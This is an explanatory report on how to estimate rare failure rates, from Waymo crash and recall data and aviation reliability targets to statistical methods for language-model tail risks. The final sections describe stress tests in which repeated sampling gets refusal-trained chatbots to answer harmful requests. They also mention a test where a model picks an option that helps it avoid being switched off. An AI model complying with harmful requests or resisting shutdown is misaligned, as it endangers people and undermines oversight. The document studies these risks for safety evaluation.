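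Researchers outside the company have also found a lower crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, put Waymo's rate in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute cautioned that differences in reporting rules and standards make it hard to compare human drivers with automated ones. For example, two drivers who bump fenders in a car park may not report it, while a robotaxi company may have to. That difference would make robotaxis look worse than they are, but it matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually hear about.

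Raw crash counts can also overstate the danger of a system. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo's share may be high only because it drives most of the autonomous miles, which can't be checked without each company's mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives a better comparison because it accounts for mileage. It reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows a falling crash rate per million miles.

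### How a safe average can hide a recurring failure

Waymo's crash rate can be low despite the freeway failures, partly because most of those failures were not crashes. Waymo says that the closed-lane events this autumn involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics. Crash data can also miss such events in Phoenix. Federal data at the time of the June recall contained only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near the area's freeways, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, and none involved a construction zone. Yet the recall filing lists six entries into construction zones there in April alone.

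Even if some of the entries had injured people, the average might hardly have changed. Suppose human drivers have 30 injury crashes per 10 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 5.4, or 82% fewer. If closed lanes caused one more injury crash per 10 million miles, the fleet's rate would rise to 6.4, which is still 79% below the human rate.

If one mile in 1,000 passes a closed lane, however, the additional crash happened within 10,000 miles of driving. Human drivers would have 0.03 injury crashes over that distance at their usual rate, so this invented fleet is more than 30 times as dangerous as human drivers near closed lanes.

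The average shows whether robotaxis injure fewer people overall. But the DMV had to decide whether the cars should drive on freeways where crews are at work, and the rate near closed lanes matters more for that decision. The people at risk also differ, since safer intersections across town don't protect road workers.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Studies of medical device recalls cover many more products than the Waymo filings, but in less detail. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (about 6%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by a delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within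 a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

The early recalls suggest that many problems come to light soon after doctors start using a device, though the 43% probably exaggerates this because devices that the agency cleared in 2024 had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall. The date of a recall also shows when a company acted, which may be long after the first wrong result. Some recalls may have nothing to do with a learned model, since an AI-enabled scanner can have a faulty cable.

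The 60 devices averaged about three recalls each. As with Waymo, more corrections often followed the first, although a single problem can produce several entries in the recall records.

### What incident data cannot show

The number of vehicles recalled doesn't measure how often a system fails. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after 13 entries because all of the vehicles ran the affected software, and its filing listed 100% of them as having the defect. The three freeway and flood recalls total 12,150 vehicles, but Waymo has far fewer than that, and most of its cars presumably fall under all three.

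Incident data also leave out most near misses. If a car drifts towards traffic cones and corrects itself at the last moment, the company's logs may record the event, but it will not appear in a recall filing unless the company decides that it matters. Hospitals may have even less data, because a radiologist who notices a program's mistake may ignore the output without anyone recording the error. California's reports of test drivers taking over from the software cover some near misses, but not those of driverless fleets.

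Even a complete count of failures cannot give the probability of failing at a closed lane unless we also know how many closed lanes the cars passed. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. That published count is consistent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 if the fleet passed 80,000 closed lanes in that time, or one in 100 if it passed 800. The lower rate might justify a software update, and the higher rate an immediate halt.

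The count is not enough to tell whether the June remedy helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the amount of freeway driving and the number of closures may have changed in between. Press accounts of the November recall mention no incidents between the return of public rides on 29 July and the end of September. If there were none, an engineer judging the remedy at the end of September would have seen nine weeks without a failure. But Waymo was bringing the service back gradually, so its cars may have met few closed lanes in those weeks.

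An engineer also cannot simply combine the spring and autumn entries into a larger sample, because the 24 entries come from at least three versions of the software.

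## How much failure-free operation shows that failures are rare?

A record without failures is stronger evidence that failures are rare when the system has had more chances to fail. For example, handling 3,000 closed lanes without a failure is stronger evidence than handling 30.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one use. If the uses are independent, the system gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. After such a record, an engineer can reject any value of p that would have made it unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" usually means a probability below 5%, so the largest p that the engineer cannot reject satisfies

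(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a self-driving car encounters n closed lanes without entering one, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure per closed lane is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about one in 10 after 30 closed lanes and one in 1,000 after 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that the car enters no more than one closed lane in 200, a test team needs 600 encounters in a row without a failure. If the car fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the team needs about 950 encounters in total.

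The 95% is the chance that a car that enters one closed lane in 200 would fail the test by entering at least one of 600. The other 5% of the time, it would pass. But a car that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to enter fewer than one in 200. Suppose a regulator tests 100 car models, of which 90 enter one closed lane in 200 and ten never enter any. All ten good models pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so almost a third of the models that pass are bad. To work out the probability that a model that passed is good, the regulator also needs to know how common good models were among those tested.

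### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

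The report also covers less serious harm and tests in which some failures occur. All the distances below are for 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, from a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
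| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Estimating a failure rate precisely takes a long time because the margin of error depends on the number of failures. With x failures, the margin is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so estimating a death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer takes 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of success, or 5 billion for a 50% chance.

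*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like those of Mobileye and Volvo, uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and it hardly matters for tests that expect about 100 deaths. It does matter for very safe cars, though. If a fleet's death rate is 90% below the human rate, the formula that gave 5 billion miles gives only 31 million, which is too few because even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million.

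Another critic, in a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asks why the test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before deployment. Waymo, for instance, reports more than 270 million driverless miles, which come mostly from carrying passengers. That total is close to the RAND figure, but the rule of three requires miles without a death, driven by cars that stay the same.

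### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions, one in a billion hours, is much harder to demonstrate. The rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of operation for a single unit.

The ceiling is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets the ceiling has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft may carry many such systems. The same figures imply that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the test would need.

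*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists maximum failure rates for other uses, from about one failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions in cars to one per 1,000 hours for low-risk aviation systems. Even the limit for low-risk aviation systems would allow a vision system that processes ten images a second only one dangerous error in 36 million images.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether debugging could shorten the test. In reliability growth modelling, engineers fix each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They assumed that this trend would continue until the program had a one-in-a-billion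 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the remaining faults take longer to find.

Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that the last fault would still take 42 years in a system that receives one input a minute and is tested at 1,000 times its normal speed. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so their tests can't be sped up much.

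These results concern conventional software, but they don't depend on how engineers wrote the program, so they also apply to learned components. The problem is worse for learned components because their design gives engineers less evidence to add to the test record.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend attaching failure probabilities to software, because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They report that some practitioners reject the practice entirely, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini also say they have not set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. For example, faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, although engineers then have to trust the simulation and the program that checks its results.

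More modest targets are feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that figure.

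Designers can sometimes replace one extreme target with two modest ones. Suppose a learned driving system makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and a separate emergency stop fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the combination fails once in a billion hours. The team would need 30,000 successful stops and 300,000 failure-free hours of driving, which 100 cars could complete in about four months.

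Engineers can rarely justify assuming independence. Fog that hides a lorry from the driving system may also hide it from the sensor that triggers the stop. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Directly testing independence at the level of one failure in a billion hours would take as long as testing the whole system.

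### Even odds of another failure-free period

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but an operator may want to know how much longer the system will run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini worked this out in 1993 for an observer whose only evidence is the system's past operation without failure.

They represented this ignorance by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ survives a test of length T with probability e^(−λT), so after a clean test the plausibility of each rate is proportional to that number. High rates become implausible and low ones remain. The system survives a further period t with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the remaining plausible rates gives

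P(no failure in the next t) = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the result is one half. A fleet that has run for nine weeks without failure has a 50% chance of running another nine without one, a 10% chance of running another 81, and a 95% chance of running another three days. An observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a billion more with a 50% chance.

The result depends somewhat on the prior chosen to represent ignorance of the failure rate. A common alternative gives more weight to low rates and raises the probability of another T hours without failure from 50% to 71%. That difference is tiny compared with the gap between the thousands of hours that can feasibly be tested and a target of a billion.

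Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before wide use. If a company limited each stage of its expansion to a nineteenth of the miles it had already driven without a failure, the chance of a failure in any one stage would be 5% by the formula. After about 14 stages the company would have doubled its mileage, and the chance of at least one failure along the way would still be one half. Expanding in stages therefore doesn't make a failure less likely by that point, but it lets the company stop soon after one happens, before many more cars are on the road.

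### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified its emergency stop or run it for years in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with a test record, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one. If they choose a prior for convenience, they add beliefs they don't hold, and those beliefs can determine the answer when the record contains no failures.

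In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few prior beliefs and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to RAND's question of whether a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.

The assessor first states their beliefs. In the main example, the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, or ε = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded (θ = 0.9). The assessor is also certain that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

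Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The next step is to find the one that gives the least confidence in the car after a clean record. This prior puts the 90% probability exactly at the goal, because a better car would be more likely to produce a clean record, and the record would then count more in the car's favour. It puts the other 10% at the human death rate, p = 1.09 per 100 million miles, or just above it, because a car that barely misses the requirement could easily have a clean record, while a much worse car would soon have failed.

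Finally, the assessor updates this worst-case prior. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Confidence in the goal reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. The two methods require the same mileage when the starting confidence is just under 50%.

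The required mileage is lower almost entirely because of the assessor's initial belief. A car with the human death rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the test only about halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. Whether 69 million miles are enough therefore depends on whether the initial 90% confidence was justified.

According to Zhao and colleagues, support for a strong belief in a car's safety could come from safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, from simulation, or from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore give 90%. Success here means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and by the rule of three, showing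 just one such success would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

The method is much more conservative when people have died. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with 43 deaths would need to drive 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. The worst-case prior here puts the 90% on the best car that the assessor considers possible, with one death in 10^15 miles, because such a car would almost never have 43 deaths. It puts the other 10% on a car with the required death rate, which would lead to about 690 deaths in 79 billion miles. The fleet must drive about that far before 43 deaths is so far below the expected number that the nearly perfect car becomes the better explanation.

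The prior that is most pessimistic about whether the failure rate is below a given limit is not the most pessimistic about the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic, so an assessor cannot rely on the same pessimistic-looking prior for every question.

### Repeated, unfamiliar and unnoticed cases

All of these calculations assume that uses are independent, but uses are often related. If a fleet passes 60 closures ten times each, and every car reacts to a given closure in the same way, the fleet has 600 passes but only 60 independent tests. The upper limit on its failure probability is then one in 20 instead of one in 200. The seven Waymo cars that entered construction zones on the same day are a reason to suspect that failures within a fleet are related. Zhao and colleagues assume that miles are independent and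 list correlated failures as future work.

Deaths are not independent either, because one crash can kill several people. The website Driverless Future therefore criticises the RAND report for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes. By the site's figures, 35,091 deaths came from 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes would raise the report's 275 million miles to about 300 million.

The test must also match the operational profile. A member of a mailing list for safety engineers noted that 100 cars could show an acceptable crash rate within a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, in the same range and with the same frequency.

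Even a small mismatch between the test and service can matter greatly. Suppose a car handles 600 closed lanes in a test without failing, but 1% of the closed lanes it will meet in service are of a kind missing from the test. The test gives no evidence about that 1%. In the worst case the car fails at all of them, which raises the upper limit on its overall failure probability from 0.5% to about 1.5%. To support a claimed failure probability of one in a million, the test would have to leave out less than one in a million of the cases met in service, unless engineers have other evidence about the missing cases.

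A clean record is also good evidence that failures are rare only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the test team spots only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. This is a minor problem for crashes, which are usually obvious, but a serious one for missed tumours, which can go unnoticed.

### What an update does to the record

The strictest view is that miles driven by earlier versions don't count as evidence about a new one. The hypothetical fleet described earlier, which covers 2 million miles a week, would need more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles. If its operator releases a new model every month, each version will drive only about 9 million miles before it is replaced.

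A small update can have a large effect, which is a reason to discard the old record of failure-free operation even when little has changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound. They also cited evidence that some large programs eventually stop improving, because a further fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

Zhao and colleagues propose a middle course. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, then again uses the worst prior. The same method applies to a move to a new city. The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and that the assessor was initially 90% confident that it met its goal. The last row applies the published formula to an update that is as likely as not to make the system worse.

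| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |

A 1% doubt that the update did no harm requires 19 million miles of new driving, because the old version's record cannot reduce that doubt. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it slightly worse than a human driver. The old version's 69 million miles are what one would expect if it was nearly perfect, so only new miles count against this possibility. At 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor's strong belief in the old version meeting its goal doesn't carry over, which leaves only the weaker belief that the update did no harm.

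The proposal therefore depends on φ, which developers would have to support with simulation and with tests that repeat earlier situations. A fix that achieves nothing still counts as "no worse", so Waymo's June software could have met this condition and kept entering closed lanes. Retraining is harder to judge because it may improve how the software handles cones but worsen how it handles barrels, and the overall effect then depends on how often the fleet meets each.

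Another approach is to use a growth model to predict how often cars will need human take-overs, based on the decline over past releases. Zhao and colleagues had earlier done this with 51 months of Waymo's data. They consider the predictions useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. Test drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the software improves. The average can also fall even when some releases are worse than the one before. If the newest release is much worse, the model will keep predicting improvement until failures occur.

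Developers can also keep part of the system unchanged. If the emergency stop stays the same while the driving model changes every month, 30,000 successful stops are still evidence about the stop's reliability. But each new model makes different mistakes, so the stop may be needed in situations that were rare or absent when engineers tested it.

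## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

By the rule of three, a team needs three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs. A team that can do only 10,000 runs can learn more from them in two ways. It can change the test so that failures become common, then correct the result for the change. Or it can leave the test as it is, measure how close each run came to failing, and extrapolate from the runs that came closest.

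### Importance sampling

Suppose a simulated car crashes in one ordinary run out of a million. Engineers change the simulated traffic so that other drivers cut in sharply far more often, and the car now crashes in one run out of 100. To recover the ordinary crash rate, they give each run a weight, which is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the number of all runs:

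estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n runs, h is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise, p is the run's probability in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the altered traffic. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

If 10,000 runs produce 100 crashes, each with a weight of 1/10,000, the estimated crash probability per run is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The margin of error with 100 crashes is about 20%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes and reach the same margin.

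The estimate is correct on average if the altered traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. But suppose half of ordinary crashes involve cut-ins and the other half involve a stalled lorry, which the altered traffic leaves as rare as before. In 99.5% of tests with 10,000 runs, no lorry crash occurs, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5%, a single lorry crash with a weight of about 1 raises the estimate to roughly 100 times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many tests, but the engineers run only one, so they will almost always get an estimate that looks precise but is too low.

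The ideal altered traffic would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary traffic. Engineers would need to know all the crashes already to build it, so they search for an approximation.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network for this search. Their study was on the cover of *Nature* in March 2023, according to a notice from CCAT, a research centre that helped to fund it (*Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, 2023), so the driving software they tested is older than that of today's robotaxis.

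Recordings of human driving gave a probability for each manoeuvre of the surrounding cars. In the altered traffic, most cars kept these probabilities, but at critical moments the network set the probability that one nearby car would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. For each manoeuvre, the original probability was divided by the altered one, and the product of these ratios was the weight of the run. If the network had altered every manoeuvre, the product would have varied enormously between runs and made the estimate unreliable.

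Training the network was difficult because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The researchers therefore trained it only on moments when a crash was a real possibility. In their basic experiment, in which a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway, this excluded 99.8% of the time steps.

In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs. In the altered traffic, it crashed 3.2 times in 1,000, or about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the margin of error, as did the rates for each type of crash. Getting the margin down to 30% took 190 million ordinary runs but only about 91,000 altered ones, or 2,100 times fewer.

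The saving is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the weights were uneven. A 30% margin requires about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic but about 290 in the altered traffic. The check against ordinary traffic also has limited power, because its 234 million runs would contain only about 37 crashes at the measured rate, and fewer of any one type.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks and added virtual traffic to what its software perceived. They reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. That is too many to run on a track, so these two estimates could not be checked against ordinary-traffic tests, as the simulated ones were.

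All of these results depend on how realistic the simulator is. The weights correct for the difference between altered and ordinary simulated traffic, but not for differences between simulated and real traffic. If cut-ins caused all the crashes, and drivers on the road cut in twice as often as the recorded drivers, the estimate would be half the true rate no matter how many simulations the team ran.

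The study varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. It left out weather and temporary changes to the road, so the car never encountered a lane closed by cones. Feng and colleagues suggest collecting more data to add such conditions, but that is hard to do when the triggering condition is rare. To weight a run in which a gap opens in a row of cones, for example, engineers have to know how often such gaps occur on real roads.

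### Splitting and stress testing

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure in stages. Suppose engineers record how close a simulated car comes to the vehicle ahead. They make 1,000 runs and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. They copy these until they have 1,000 again and vary the copies slightly, rejecting any change that takes a run back above the cut-off. Then they keep the closest 100 of the new set, and so on. If 100 of the 1,000 runs in the sixth round end in a collision, each round has contributed a factor of one tenth, and the estimated probability is one in a million. In general, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write it, the failure probability is a product of larger ones:

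P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

If the varied copies were independent of one another, the estimate from these 6,000 runs would have a standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. In practice, copies of the same run tend to resemble one another, which makes the error larger.

Splitting needs a score that rises as the system approaches failure. A score based on the gap to the vehicle ahead works well for collisions because the gap shrinks beforehand. But when a car classifies a closed lane as open with full confidence, there may be no such warning until it passes the cones.

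In adaptive stress testing, engineers train a program to steer the simulated surroundings towards a failure, without trying to estimate how often one would happen. Feng and colleagues ran such a search, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest the test car and earned 20 points for each crash. In one crash, a car cut in and the test car swerved into a vehicle in the next lane. In another, three cars boxed the test car in. Engineers can use such cases to improve the software, but a crash that needs three badly timed manoeuvres may be too rare to matter.

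Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, look for failures that are both likely and severe. They sample conditions, such as the wind around a swarm of drones, with a probability proportional to

(how likely the condition is) × e^(cost of the outcome)

The program therefore samples a condition as often as one that is 2.7 times as common in reality but has a cost one unit lower. It then adjusts the design to withstand the sampled failures, and samples again because the new design has different weaknesses. It found a more varied set of failures than programs that search for the single worst case nearby. The sample doesn't give a failure rate, though, because how often each condition appears in it depends on the units in which the designer measures cost. Like importance sampling, the method also requires knowing how likely each condition is. Its faster version requires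 a simulator that lets a computer calculate how a small change in any condition would change the cost.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can be tested without a separate simulator, because the test can run the same software that users will. It remains uncertain which inputs users will send.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small models. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment next, given random inputs of one type, such as fragments of Python code. They picked targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had to estimate these probabilities from the equivalent of about 65,000 samples.

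Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the target word more likely. A competing method used the numbers the model computes internally just before it picks a word. It split each set of numbers into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

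However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to work out by treating the function as random.

Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a company would not have the true probabilities, since those are what it is trying to estimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest words. Instead of importance sampling, they propose splitting, applied to the model's internal numbers.

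Which method wins depends on how the scoring treats errors in each direction. With true probability p and estimate q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Recombination can beat splitting under such a penalty because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, splitting did better in two of the three models and roughly tied in the third. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. But both studies concern single words from models with at most four layers, a much simpler case than a harmful answer by a deployed chatbot.

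*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. To see enough harmful replies, the researchers sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

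### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

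Another program decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then sampling 10,000 replies per request would produce at least one false flag for about 63% of the requests, even if the model never complied. An error rate that is negligible in an ordinary test can therefore make false flags outnumber real failures in this one.

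*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a practice from electronics, where engineers raise the temperature or voltage of a component to expose its weaknesses sooner. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts, repeating each prompt up to 100 times. In a conventional test that used each prompt three times, all four models had high safety scores, from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With more repeats, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts.

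That drop is partly automatic, since a prompt has more chances to fail in 100 attempts than in three. The repeats are more useful for measuring each prompt's failure rate. Broadwater multiplies the average rate by the expected number of queries to forecast the number of failures in a deployment. This assumes that users send prompts like those in the test.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. About 6% of replies from the model GPT-OSS-20B were gibberish, while Gemma 3N produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14% of cases. An operator worried about compliance with harmful requests would rank these models differently from one that needs readable answers. Broadwater treats repeated replies as independent, but warns that shared conditions on a company's servers could make the margins of error too narrow.

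### Extending a line from near-failures

Importance sampling has to produce failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that producing many severe ones may be dangerous even in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by extrapolating from queries that came close to causing a failure.

They first measure each query's failure probability p, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific reply, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the reply to appear. They then convert p into a score, using natural logarithms:

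ψ = −log(−log p)

Finally, they look at the survival function S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. They assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Suppose in a test, one query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Raising the threshold by 0.5 then makes queries that score above it ten times rarer. Extending this pattern gives the last two rows of the table.

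| Share of queries above the score | Score ψ | Failure probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 0.19 |

So a company that tested 1,000 queries and found none that failed more than about once in 100 replies would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail in almost one reply in five. If users send each of the 100,000 queries once, the line also implies five or six failures from queries that score above −2.0. Only about 5% of these failures come from queries that score above −0.5. Most come from the much larger number of queries that each fail rarely.

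The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a small change in those scores can change the forecast a lot. If one query in 1,000 had scored above −1.6 instead of −1.5, the forecast for one in 100,000 would drop from 0.19 to 0.11.

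### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models. For each of 19 topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to obtain dangerous information. The researchers fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Larger tests gave better forecasts. Forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

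The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion would rarely change a decision. The average differences between forecast and actual probabilities were below 0.02.

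Those queries asked for one exact reply, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any reply containing a key term as a failure. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The method was also tested on ordinary instructions to an assistant, such as those assigning it a role and a personality. The failure was choosing a harmful option in a multiple-choice question, such as one that helped the model avoid being switched off. When no instruction in the test had made the model favour the harmful option, the method's forecast of the highest failure probability was off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. The advantage is modest, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

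The researchers checked forecasts only for sets of queries up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because they had to score the larger set to do so. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they have not shown that it does. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to a model's refusals.

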